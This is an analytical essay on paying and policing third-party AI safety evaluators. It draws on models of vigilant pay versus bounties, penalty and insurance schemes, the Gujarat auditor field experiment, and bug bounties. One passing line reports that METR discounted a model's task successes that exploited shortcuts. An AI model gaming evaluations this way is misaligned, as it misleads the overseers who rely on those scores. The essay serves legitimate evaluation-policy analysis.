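| Always safe | *r*ₕ = −1 | *r*ₗ = 0 | *r*ₕ + *g* = 0.2 | *r*ₗ + *g* = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | *r*ₕ + *gp*ₕ = −0.28 | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ = 0 | *r*ₕ + *gp*ₕ² = −0.568 | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ² = 0 |
| Conditionally safe | *r*ₕ = −1 | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ = 0 | *r*ₕ + *g* = 0.2 | *r*ₗ + *gp*ₗ² = 0 |

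The last row matters most. Conditionally safe companies take precautions for fear of a high-quality regulator, so it has nobody to catch. Under a bounty it earns nothing and loses 1, while a low-quality regulator breaks even. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because the high-quality regulator still collects none of it. If low-quality regulators occasionally catch an unsafe company, a larger bounty makes low quality more attractive.

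Under vigilant pay, the high-quality regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2. The low-quality regulator's companies misbehave, the government finds out, and the regulator is left with 0. High quality pays better whenever

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

With the paper's numbers, *g* must exceed 1, which is the extra cost of high quality. It must be larger if low-quality regulators sometimes succeed, because they then keep some of the money. For example, if they catch half of unsafe companies, *g* must exceed 1.33.

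The paper also reports a simulation of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers and rarely try something new. Under bounties, regulators settled on low quality, and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe. Under vigilant pay, high quality became common but not permanent. When companies happen to drift towards always being safe, a low-quality regulator has nothing to miss, so it earns 1.2 while a high-quality one earns 0.2. Regulators then switch to low quality, and unsafe companies return.

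### Companies that stay unsafe

A good regulator whose companies are unsafe whatever it does loses 0.568 under vigilant pay and 0.28 under a bounty. To break even, it would need a vigilant payment of about 2.78 or a bounty of about 1.67. An evaluator that specialises in the most troubled developers would therefore prefer bounties.

This difference comes entirely from the squared detection rate in the vigilant formula, which makes sense if the regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. If the government judged each company separately, the regulator would receive *g* for catching it and nothing otherwise, as under a bounty. The published simulations may have worked this way. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the journal version of the paper, reports that at *g* = 2 regulators choose high quality even when companies are unsafe. At that payment,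 the squared formula gives them a loss of 0.28 and the unsquared one a profit of 0.2.

The authors don't regard low pay in this situation as purely a defect. Outside the dilemma zone, some risks may be small enough that society would prefer companies to move fast, and regulators that can't deter companies will stop investing rather than slow them down. That argument is much weaker for hazards such as biological weapons, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the authors favour larger payments when outsiders bear a large share of the harm.

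In the journal version, combining the schemes made the system collapse when just 20% of the money was paid as bounties. This may be because the vigilant part of a payment of 1.2 was then 0.96, just below the extra cost of high quality. A 10% share, which leaves 1.08 and so covers that cost, did little damage in the simulations. A government with a larger budget could probably afford a larger share of bounties.

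Even a careful AI developer may release a model with flaws it doesn't know about, but the case against bounties also assumes that a safe company has no failures to find. A high-quality evaluator with the paper's 60% detection rate would break even on a bounty of 5 if one engagement in three contained a failure. Bounties can therefore work for jailbreaks as long as jailbreaks remain common. Bova et al. also exclude bug bounties that companies run themselves, because these companies want to fix the flaws and nobody punishes them for having any. They expect problems if a regulator starts penalising companies based on bounty results.

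They also object to bounties for reasons that don't depend on the equations. A regulator paid per failure may exaggerate what it finds, especially when companies are behaving well. A reputation system can have the same effect without a formal bounty. If evaluators win contracts by being known for dramatic discoveries, careful work that finds nothing does little to help them win more.

### When evaluators can refuse

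In the model, every regulator works with whichever companies it gets, though the authors acknowledge that real regulators might stay out of the market. The effect of a penalty for missed failures can be illustrated with the simple acceptance model, in which an evaluator weighs its fee against its costs and risks. Adding the penalty to that model shows how much staying out could matter. This extension isn't in their paper, and the dollar figures are invented.

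Suppose that an evaluation pays $300,000 and costs $200,000, and that the evaluator owes $2 million if a failure it missed later comes to light. If the chance of this is *m*, the evaluator expects to make

$300,000 − $200,000 − *m* × $2,000,000

The evaluator should accept only if *m* is below 5%. At 15%, the expected penalty is $300,000, and the fee would have to be $500,000 for it to break even.

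The chance *m* is the product of the chances that the model has a serious failure, that the evaluator overlooks it and that someone discovers it afterwards. In an easy case these might be 10%, 20% and 75%, which makes *m* 1.5%. In a hard case they might be 50%, 40% and 75%, which makes *m* 15%. Even if both cases cost $200,000 to run, the evaluator needs a fee of $230,000 for the first and $500,000 for the second. A difficulty score that counts only staff time and computing would give both cases the same fee, and the evaluator would refuse the hard one.

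The penalty does give an evaluator that accepts a case a reason to be thorough. If $60,000 of extra expert time lowers *m* from 15% to 10%, it saves $100,000 in expected penalties. If the evaluator only had to return its $300,000 fee after a miss, it could accept cases with an *m* of up to 33%. But the extra expert time would then save only $15,000, so the evaluator wouldn't pay for it. A penalty large enough to make careful work on hard cases worthwhile therefore has to come with a much higher fee for those cases.

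Bova et al. reach a similar view of fines. In their simulations, a large enough fine eliminated low-quality auditing except where risks were lowest. But they warn that nobody might participate if good auditors were also likely to be fined.

Financial auditors seem to respond to risk in roughly this way. *Risk management in client acceptance decisions* used one audit firm's records to show that the firm was less likely to accept risky clients. When it planned to charge a higher rate, the firm was less reluctant to accept clients that might go bankrupt or whose shares were publicly traded. *Auditor Litigation, Audit Office Pricing, and Client Acceptance* found that offices sued over a failed audit raised their fees, even for clients uninvolved in the lawsuit, and became less likely to take on new engagements. Neither finding isolates the effect of a penalty. For example, the sued offices may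 have taken on fewer engagements partly because some potential clients avoided them.

AI evaluators have much less money to lose than large accounting firms. Tech Policy Press describes many assessors as relatively small. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, was seeking $13 million to pay 14 staff and run for two years, and had raised $7.5 million. For an evaluator with a budget of that size, a $2 million penalty would equal nearly four months of spending.

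The penalty might also not work on a small evaluator that can't afford to pay it in full. An evaluator with only $500,000 can't lose more than that, so the case in the example becomes worth taking for any *m* up to 20%. The penalty would then drive away well-funded evaluators and leave the hard cases to those with little money to lose. The client could require a deposit or insurance, but either would keep out some small specialists.

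### Evaluators as insurers

A commenter on an AI safety forum proposed that the developer collect the penalty for a miss. The developer pays the evaluator a fee and receives a much larger sum if the evaluator misses something, so the evaluator is partly selling insurance. With the figures above, a developer whose case has a 15% chance of a penalty pays $500,000 and gets back $300,000 on average, for a net cost of $200,000, which is the cost of the work. If the government kept the penalty, the developer's net cost would be the full $500,000.

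Who receives the penalty for a missed failure affects how many cases evaluators refuse. *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, by Laux and Newman, models financial auditors who can reject clients. In the model, larger damages paid to investors led to fewer rejections, because investors who expect compensation offer the client better terms, which lets the client pay the auditor more. Legal fees and damage to the auditor's reputation had the opposite effect, because neither compensates investors. Stricter liability increases both the damages and these other losses, and rejections were lowest when liability was moderate.

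The forum proposal needs a limit on the payment, as its author recognised. If a failure costs the developer $1.5 million but the evaluator then owes it $2 million, the developer profits from the failure and has a reason to hide the flaw. Even a smaller payment somewhat weakens the developer's reasons to prevent failures. The two sides also have to agree on *m*, and the developer usually knows more about its model. An evaluator that suspects the developer of concealing problems will ask for more money or refuse.

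The contract could penalise only negligence, so that an evaluator that did competent work owes nothing. This should reduce refusals, but Rothenberg points out in a study of auditor liability that such a rule gives auditors the new option of doing just enough to meet the minimum standard. An AI evaluator might run every test on the approved list and ignore a strange result that the list doesn't cover.

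An insurance company could bear the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, so that whoever assesses the risk has capital at stake. An insurer could pay evaluators an ordinary fee and absorb the losses from their misses across many clients. It might also fund tests that no single developer would pay for. A blog post for LawAI, a legal research group, by an author who works in AI insurance makes this argument by comparison with fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole neighbourhood gains more from preventing fires than any one homeowner does.

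For now, insurers know too little to price this risk well. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safety controls exist. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. AI insurers would need evaluators to supply the missing information, and the insurers could themselves avoid hard cases by refusing cover or charging a very high premium.

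### Whether companies can see quality

Vigilant pay gives regulators a stronger incentive than bounties to be good only if companies can see how good their regulator is. If they can't, and a fixed share of them is unsafe, a high-quality regulator gains *g* × *p*ₕ × the share of unsafe companies under either scheme. Bounties pay it for the unsafe companies it catches, while vigilant pay, with each company judged separately, lets it keep money that a low-quality regulator would lose on those same companies. With *g* = 5, high quality is worth its extra cost only if at least a third of companies are unsafe. Vigilant pay still gives regulators more money overall, which may keep them in the market.

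*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) assumes less visibility in its model of audits that check whether a company has properly removed people's data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data and the auditor chooses how closely to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first.

AI evaluation probably falls between the two assumptions. A developer that hires the same evaluator repeatedly learns which tests it runs and how many hours its experts spend. But outside evaluators often arrive a week or two before release, when the developer has already made most of its safety decisions, so a thorough evaluator can influence those decisions only if the developer expected one. A developer that can see evaluators' quality might also choose a more lenient one. The model rules this out by matching companies with regulators, although its authors expect companies to pay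 more for regulators that judge them favourably.

Later work from the same group adds the public. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), users decide whether to trust an AI system, and in one version they can consider its regulator's past performance. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators. Regulators in that game earn money when users trust and adopt AI, so a lenient regulator with a public record can lose income even if the government takes nothing back. But users can only react to missed failures that someone has discovered.

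### Who discovers the misses

Vigilant pay assumes that the government learns about every unsafe company that a regulator lets through. If it discovers only a fraction *d* of them, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time, and the condition becomes

*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (*d* × (1 − *p*ₗ²))

This also extends the paper's formula. With the paper's other numbers, the payment has to exceed 2 if the government discovers half of the misses and 4 if it discovers a quarter. The paper's payment of 1.2 is enough only if the government discovers more than 83% of them.

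Bova and colleagues stress that governments would need to monitor AI companies closely. A government would need considerable technical skill to reach a high discovery rate, and one with that skill might wonder why it needs private regulators. The best reason to use them is that the government can check a sample of their work instead of evaluating every model. But sampling lowers *d*, so the payment at stake has to grow. Bova et al. also note that if auditing deters unsafe behaviour, incidents become rare, and the government has little evidence of which auditors would have caught them.

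Hadfield and Clark give two examples of governments neglecting this kind of checking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was underfunded before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

A larger penalty may lead to less checking of auditors' reports. In *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026), an auditor is penalised only if someone checks a clean report and finds it wrong. The auditor's effort is proportional to the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check, so doubling the penalty while halving that chance would leave effort unchanged. When the checker decides afterwards how much to check, a larger penalty leads them to check less, because they expect the auditor to have been careful. Effort still rises, but by less than if the amount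 of checking had stayed the same.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls a stronger version of this effect the "paradox of penalties". In the simplest inspection games, a larger penalty lowers the rate of inspection and leaves the rate of violations unchanged. The paper cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspection, but people also responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. This suggests that penalties for evaluators would have some effect, though less than a client might hope if it spent less on back-checks as a result.

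The client can avoid this problem by committing in advance to a fixed rate of back-checks. Gao and colleagues compare this with letting expert reviewers decide which reports look suspicious. In their model, expert judgement works better if the experts can tell good reports from bad ones reliably enough, but the case for a fixed rate gets stronger as checks become more expensive. AI back-checks are expensive, and nobody knows how well experts can spot a poor evaluation from its report, so committing in advance seems safer. The checks should include reports that found nothing wrong, since that is where missed failures would be.

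A back-check also works poorly if the checker shares the evaluator's blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns of this problem when one AI system audits another built on the same underlying model. Suppose an evaluator and a checker each miss 20% of failures. The checker finds 80% of the failures the evaluator missed if their misses are independent, but only 40% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

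In a related design, other evaluators decide whether an evaluator has made a mistake. In *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), auditors check add-ons for AI agents, put down a deposit of tokens and lose some of it when the majority votes against them. In a simulation with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, fully honest ones grew their deposits from 100 to about 189 tokens over 600 rounds. Those who were right 80% of the time reached about 148, so evaluators in the simulation could survive being penalised for occasional mistakes. The malicious ones lost almost everything. But the design assumes that most auditors are honest and that the majority's verdict is correct. An evaluator that alone notices a new kind of danger would lose part of its deposit, so the design is a poor way to reward work on hard cases.

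### A few large companies

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, while the main simulation had 50. When Bova et al. reduced the number of companies to 10, vigilant pay had a weaker effect. Companies' behaviour became more random, and regulators chose high quality less often in the dilemma zone, where it mattered most. Reducing the number of regulators to 10 changed nothing, but the model doesn't include competition between regulators.

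It is also doubtful that large AI companies make decisions by copying successful peers, as the authors acknowledge. This matters less than it might seem, because they derive the condition for *g* by assuming that everyone thinks ahead, and vigilant pay still beats bounties under that assumption. The simulations mainly show how often regulators would end up choosing high quality, and those frequencies are not very reliable when there are only a few companies.

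The larger problem with a small market may be that the government can't carry out its threats. Hadfield and Clark say that regulators will take the loss of a licence seriously only if companies can easily switch to another regulator. If only two organisations in the country can test for biological risks and one misses something, revoking its licence would leave every developer dependent on the other, so the government might well overlook the mistake.

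### Harms too large to pay for

No penalty can match the harm from the worst failures. If a missed flaw contributes to a disaster that costs $10 billion, an evaluator with $5 million can pay at most 0.05% of the damage. It would lose no more than if it had missed a flaw that cost $5 million, so the penalty gives it no extra financial reason to look for the worse flaw. The forum commenter made the same point about human extinction, which would leave nobody to collect the penalty.

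Charging in advance solves part of this problem. Trout (2024) proposes compulsory disaster insurance for AI developers, with a fee for each large training run that depends on its risk. The developer pays whether or not anything goes wrong, and some of the money could fund safety research. This gives developers a reason to reduce risks that a regulator can measure, but it doesn't penalise an evaluator for missing one. To penalise the evaluator, someone has to find the missed risk before it causes harm, for example by having a second team test the same model soon after the first has cleared it.

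## A field experiment on auditors' pay and assignment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers randomly moved about half the plants to a system in which plants no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors. The experiment also included back-checks of auditors' work. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The experiment is strong evidence that incentives affect auditors' honesty, but weaker evidence about which cases auditors would accept, because the researchers assigned the plants and paid enough to cover the cost of a typical audit.

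### The market before the experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to send a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year to sample its wastewater and chimney gases. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

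Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

A working paper with the same title, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had scaled back or closed their audit businesses to focus on environmental consulting. The acceptance model predicts this when the going fee is below the cost of honest work. But consulting may also have attracted them in its own right. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid consultants about 34,000 rupees on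 average, compared with 23,000 for an audit.

### What the researchers changed

The new system covered 233 plants in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. It had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the regulator wrote to the plant to say that it had to use this auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor. In the first year, the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit.
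- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the probability but not which visits the colleges would check. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves, so they weren't competing for the work.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged the results for six water measures and, separately, for three air pollutants, then averaged the two. A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average.

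For example, the legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river, was 30 milligrams per litre. Among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, the average back-check reading was 191 and the standard deviation was 203. An auditor who reported exactly 30 at a plant where the back-checker found 191 would score (30 − 191) / 203, or about −0.8, for that pollutant. Under this formula, a reading that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. This probably mattered little in Gujarat, because most errors there favoured the plants.

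The researchers then ranked the auditors by accuracy and paid the top half 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The lowest rate was less than the cost of properly auditing a textile plant. Because pay depended on rank, a quarter of auditors would have received that rate even if everyone had been fairly accurate.

### Effects on the reports

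Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), whereas back-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) for 73% of plants, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. If plants had been keeping their emissions just below the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

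Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than back-checkers did. The new system reduced this gap by 23 points. It didn't end false reporting, since auditors still reported 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, where back-checkers found only 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so the researchers could compare the same firm's reports under each system. The table shows how reports under the new system differed from those under the old one.

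| Measure | All auditors | Each firm compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readings reported as within the limit | 15 points lower | 18 points lower |
| Reported pollution, in standard deviations | 0.10 higher | 0.13 higher |
| Auditor's reading minus back-check, in standard deviations | 0.21 higher | 0.15 higher |

The same audit firms reported more pollution when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme. The bottom-right figure is less certain than the others. It comes from fewer back-checked readings and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is close to the figure for all auditors.

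### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The size of this effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

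The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions and many remained above the limits. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which made honest audits matter most to the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over 10 times the limit.

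The researchers also ran a parallel trial that roughly doubled the regulator's inspections, from two to four a year. In a report for the study's funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) gave a preliminary estimate that this cut pollution by about 0.1 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. They suggested that the extra inspections had little effect because the threat of punishment was still several steps away. The estimate is too imprecise to show that better audits work better than more inspections, but it gives some reason to doubt that extra inspections are enough.

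### Who audited which plants

At the start of each year, the researchers invited every certified auditor of the relevant class to take part. In both years, auditors offered to do more audits than there were plants in the scheme. Each firm then received a random set of plants, with more going to firms that had more certified teams. Under this compulsory assignment, described earlier, auditors could decline to join, but once they joined they couldn't choose plants that were cleaner or cheaper to audit.

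The demand for places suggests that auditors will accept such a programme if the fee is high enough. But the researchers estimated in the working paper that a thorough audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees, depending on the plant, so the first-year fee of 45,000 exceeded even the highest estimate. The experiment therefore had few hard cases, meaning plants that would be unprofitable to audit thoroughly. It didn't test whether auditors would have joined if some plants had cost 100,000 rupees to audit, or whether they would have accepted those plants individually for a fee that rose with difficulty. Answering these questions would take a trial that randomly varied the fee and let auditors refuse.

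The fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the average price in the old market, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who had previously taken no samples would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. On average, such an auditor would have been slightly worse off joining and working honestly. Some may have joined anyway because they had spare capacity, and others may have hoped to keep cutting corners.

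Random assignment also stopped plants from sorting themselves among auditors. Duflo and colleagues could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired for themselves. The best were unbiased, while the worst reported pollution 1.5 standard deviations too low. More accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties, even after the researchers accounted for how dirty the regulator had previously found each plant. The researchers suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants bought lenient reports. If so, the best auditors were working at the plants with the least pollution to find. This interpretation is plausible but tentative, because it rests on only 17 firms and the pay difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

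Plants could still avoid scrutiny by not submitting an audit, as about 30% did each year under both systems, despite the threat of closure. Many of them said the requirement didn't apply to them. Duflo and colleagues found indirect evidence that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that submitted nothing. Changing auditors' pay can't fix this, because auditors never get the chance to accept or refuse these plants. An AI developer can avoid scrutiny in the same way by not inviting outside evaluators.

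Assigning auditors to plants also didn't stop them from misreporting some pollutants more than others. In the working paper, the researchers compared false reports for each pollutant with how often the regulator's enforcement actions cited it. Each additional percentage point in a pollutant's share of citations went with 0.8 points more false reports of compliance under the old system and 0.6 points more under the new one. Auditors weren't just saving money on laboratory work, because they lied more about water pollutants, which are cheaper to test but more likely to get a plant into trouble, than about air pollutants. The comparison covers only eight pollutants, but it suggests that an AI evaluator with a fixed fee and no choice of model might still be lenient about the hazard most likely to delay a release.

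### Which reform did the work

The plants under the new system got all the reforms together, because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or back-checks. But reported pollution was higher from the first season, before accuracy pay began, so the other reforms must have had some effect without it.

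The researchers argue that the reforms depend on each other. A higher fee without back-checks gives an auditor no reason to do more work. Back-checks alone are weak if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the sampling. The researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

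The evidence on accuracy pay comes from its timing. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system, probably because plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is what one would expect if the bonus worked, since honest auditors would report more pollution. But the researchers had to assume that the earlier trends would have continued, and the number of audit firms in the scheme also grew from 18 to 27 that year.

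In a second test in the working paper, the share of readings reported as within the limit rose by 7 percentage points when accuracy pay began, although more honest reporting should have lowered it. The researchers thought their method handled trends in this yes-or-no measure badly, and the published article gives only the result for pollution levels. Accuracy pay probably helped, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

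In the study's *Online Appendix* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers also present what they call tentative evidence that back-checks alone make auditors more accurate. At the end of the second year, the colleges checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors who had recently been back-checked then reported more accurately at these plants, by 0.18 standard deviations, apparently because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

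### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since companies often pay for the ratings of their own debt. In one of two studies of this conflict that Duflo and colleagues summarise, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

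Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one rating agency's assessments of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The agency's surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

Neither study randomised who paid. The two agencies in the first study may have used different methods, though this wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the money at stake. Griffin and Tang avoid comparing agencies, but the two teams they studied may have differed in skill or information as well as incentives. Together with the Gujarat results, these studies are good evidence that raters and auditors tend to favour whoever pays them. They don't show whether a rater turns away issuers that are hard to assess.

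### After the experiment

According to 3ie, the nonprofit that funded the study, Gujarat's regulator changed its rules in January 2015 so that auditors would be randomly assigned and have their work double-checked. 3ie doesn't list central payment or pay for accuracy among the changes.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) later examined 26 of the scheme's audit reports, covering 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) states that only six of them assessed the total load of air pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. Some of the auditors' readings didn't match the regulator's own inspections, and the public couldn't see the reports. These findings suggest that assigning auditors centrally doesn't ensure thorough work if the regulator doesn't follow up on omissions. They don't show that the experiment's original gains disappeared, because the 26 reports covered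 power stations, refineries and other industries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles.

### Repeating an AI evaluation

Back-checks worked well in Gujarat partly because pollution is fairly easy to measure twice. The auditor and the back-checker tested for the same substances, at the same points in the plant, with the same technology and standard procedures. Half the back-checks under the new system took place within 10 days of the audit visit. The law also set a numerical limit for each pollutant, so both the auditor and the back-checker knew what counted as a failure.

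An AI model is in one way easier to check than a textile plant, because its developer can save the exact version and give it to both teams. A plant's emissions change from day to day, and the plant can clean up before a visit it knows about.

But two careful teams can get different results from the same model. For instance, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 roughly halved after reviewers discounted successes that exploited shortcuts. If an evaluator counted those successes and a back-checker didn't, a formula like Gujarat's would count the whole difference as the evaluator's error. The same would happen if the back-checker got a higher score because it had a larger computing budget.

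Accuracy pay of this kind could make hard cases less attractive. An evaluator whose pay depends on agreement with a second team would earn the most by running standard tests that anyone can reproduce and avoiding open-ended investigation, whose findings a second team is least likely to repeat. Ranking evaluators against each other would make this worse, because evaluators with the most unpredictable models would fall into the lowest pay band more often than equally careful evaluators with easy ones.

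In Gujarat, this kind of luck partly averaged out. In the second year, the typical audit firm visited about six plants three times each, so its score would have been based on roughly four back-checked visits, with several pollutants at each. If 20% of engagements were back-checked, an AI evaluator that did one engagement a year would wait five years, on average, for its first back-check.

A client could reduce the problem by paying for agreement only on exact reruns. The second team would repeat a sample of the reported tests on the same version of the model, with the same prompts, tools and budget. This would show whether the evaluator ran the tests and reported them truthfully, which is close to what the Gujarat back-checks measured. The client could also ask the second team to look for problems in its own way. But a disagreement there could mean the first team was careless, or just that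 the second had a better idea, so experts should review it before anyone loses money.

Planting a known flaw in the model would avoid the dispute about who is right. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman (2012) in which the employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in Gujarat, where pollution varies on its own. The case for planted flaws is stronger in AI, where a repeat measurement may be less conclusive.

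Another difference is that back-checks would cost more for AI evaluations. In Gujarat they added about $180 per plant per year, a fifth of the audit fee, as one would expect if repeating an audit costs about as much as doing it the first time. At the same proportion, back-checks for a $300,000 AI evaluation would add $60,000 per engagement.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because evaluators are few and specialised, whereas Gujarat had around 40 active audit firms with similar qualifications. The researchers suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's affairs, and the working paper gives five years as an example. Longer assignments might suit AI companies, since arranging secure access takes time. An evaluator would then depend less on the developer's goodwill, because the developer couldn't replace it after a critical report.

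Developers might resist back-checks more than the plants did. In Gujarat, the regulator received only summaries of how accurate the auditors were and couldn't use back-check readings to punish a plant. If a second team found a dangerous flaw in an AI model, the flaw would be hard to ignore when deciding whether to release the model, so each back-check would add to the developer's risk of a costly delay.

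## Bounties and prizes: which failures paid testers look for

Testers who are paid only for the failures they find have a reason to look where failures are easiest to find. Sponsors can influence where testers look by paying more for some failures than for others. The best data come from software companies, which have paid outsiders for security bugs since the 1990s. The data suggest that a much higher reward for one kind of target draws skilled people to it, while raising bounties in general adds few reports. Bounties work less well for failures that are hard to prove, and testers aren't paid for searches that find nothing.

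### Paying more for confident mistakes

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried to steer paid testers towards the errors that mattered most. The classifier being tested scored web pages for hate speech so that companies could keep their advertisements off hateful pages. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

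The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit pages the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted human judges confirmed. In an early version, any error could earn the bonus. Workers mostly submitted harmless pages the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them.

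The researchers then split the work into separate tasks for the two kinds of error, which let them reject irrelevant pages quickly. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that an error made with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Confident errors are more useful to find because the usual checks concentrate on cases where the classifier is unsure.

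With these rules, 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% in a sample that the researchers drew evenly across confidence levels. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had classified the page as harmless with complete confidence.

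This comparison shows that paying people to search for errors worked better than sampling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scaling the bonus, because the researchers redesigned the task at the same time. The failed early version may be more useful, because it offered workers the same maximum for a trivial error as for a serious one, and they submitted trivial errors.

A sponsor would find it harder to use this rule for a language model. The classifier produced a confidence score for every page, which made the size of a mistake easy to calculate. No comparable number measures how bad it is that a chatbot gave someone partial instructions for a dangerous experiment, so an expert has to judge.

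*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a later public challenge, held in 2020, that rewarded people for finding images that leading models misclassified. The organisers wanted the ambiguous, real-world images that standard test sets tend to lack.

### How bug hunters choose targets

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked people who hunt for software bugs how they choose between bounty programmes. They had 56 hunters list everything they considered, then asked 159 to rate each factor, and interviewed 24. They used the ratings to calculate a score for each factor. If two factors have scores a and b, the probability that a hunter would rank the first higher is a/(a + b).

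| Factor in choosing a programme | Score |
|---|---|
| Scope (which products and kinds of bug count) | 0.156 |
| Expected reward | 0.120 |
| Table of rewards for different bugs | 0.117 |
| Familiarity with the technology | 0.113 |
| Promise not to sue hunters who follow the rules | 0.098 |
| How many others have already searched | 0.047 |
| Age of the programme | 0.023 |

By this measure, a bug hunter would rank scope above reward about 57% of the time. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because it gave them more places to look for bugs. They also tended to choose technologies they already knew. One looked for unpaid programmes because bugs there were easier to find. These are self-reports from people who stayed in the business, so they probably understate what drives others away.

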